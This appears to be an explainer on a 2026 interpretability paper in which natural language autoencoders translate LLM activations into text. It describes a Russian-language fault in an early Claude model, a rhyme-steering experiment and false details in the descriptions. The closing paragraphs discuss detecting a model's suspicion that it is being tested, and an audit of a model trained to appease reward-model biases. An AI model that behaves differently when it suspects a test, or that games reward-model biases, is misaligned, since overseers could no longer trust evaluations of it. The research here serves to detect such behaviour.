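A list of words doesn't show how the concepts fit together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by translating activations into short passages of text. One copy of the model being studied turns an activation *h* into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small.

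The first copy can't pass the numbers along directly, so its description has to contain information that helps the second copy rebuild them. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, which came from a middle-to-late layer. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalised large changes from that starting point.

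The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The output showed the switch to Russian but not the reason for it. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the team to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

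Descriptions can also be false. In one case, the model had to continue a rhyme about a carrot, and the description correctly suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit". But the description also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

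To test the rhyme, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made related edits throughout, and turned the edited description back into an activation. Adding the resulting difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time. The plan in the description therefore had some connection to what the model wrote, though the edit didn't reliably control the rhyme.

A false claim that the model suspects a test is much harder to catch than an invented heading, because we can check the prompt for a heading but can't observe a suspicion directly. The researchers found that such claims were more common for evaluations than for real conversations, and became less common when they made the evaluations more realistic, as they would expect if the descriptions reflected the model's suspicions. But the describing model might also recognise a test from information about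 the prompt in the activation, even if the original model hadn't drawn that conclusion. It would be useful to compare the descriptions with the judgements of a copy of the model that reads the prompt itself and decides whether it looks like a test.

Errors matter less when an investigator can check each suggestion. The team asked AI agents to find out why the model that appeased reward-model biases behaved as it did. Agents with these descriptions found the cause more often than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions helped here but not in the prediction task that Karvonen and colleagues set, perhaps because an auditor can try several leads and needs only one to be right.
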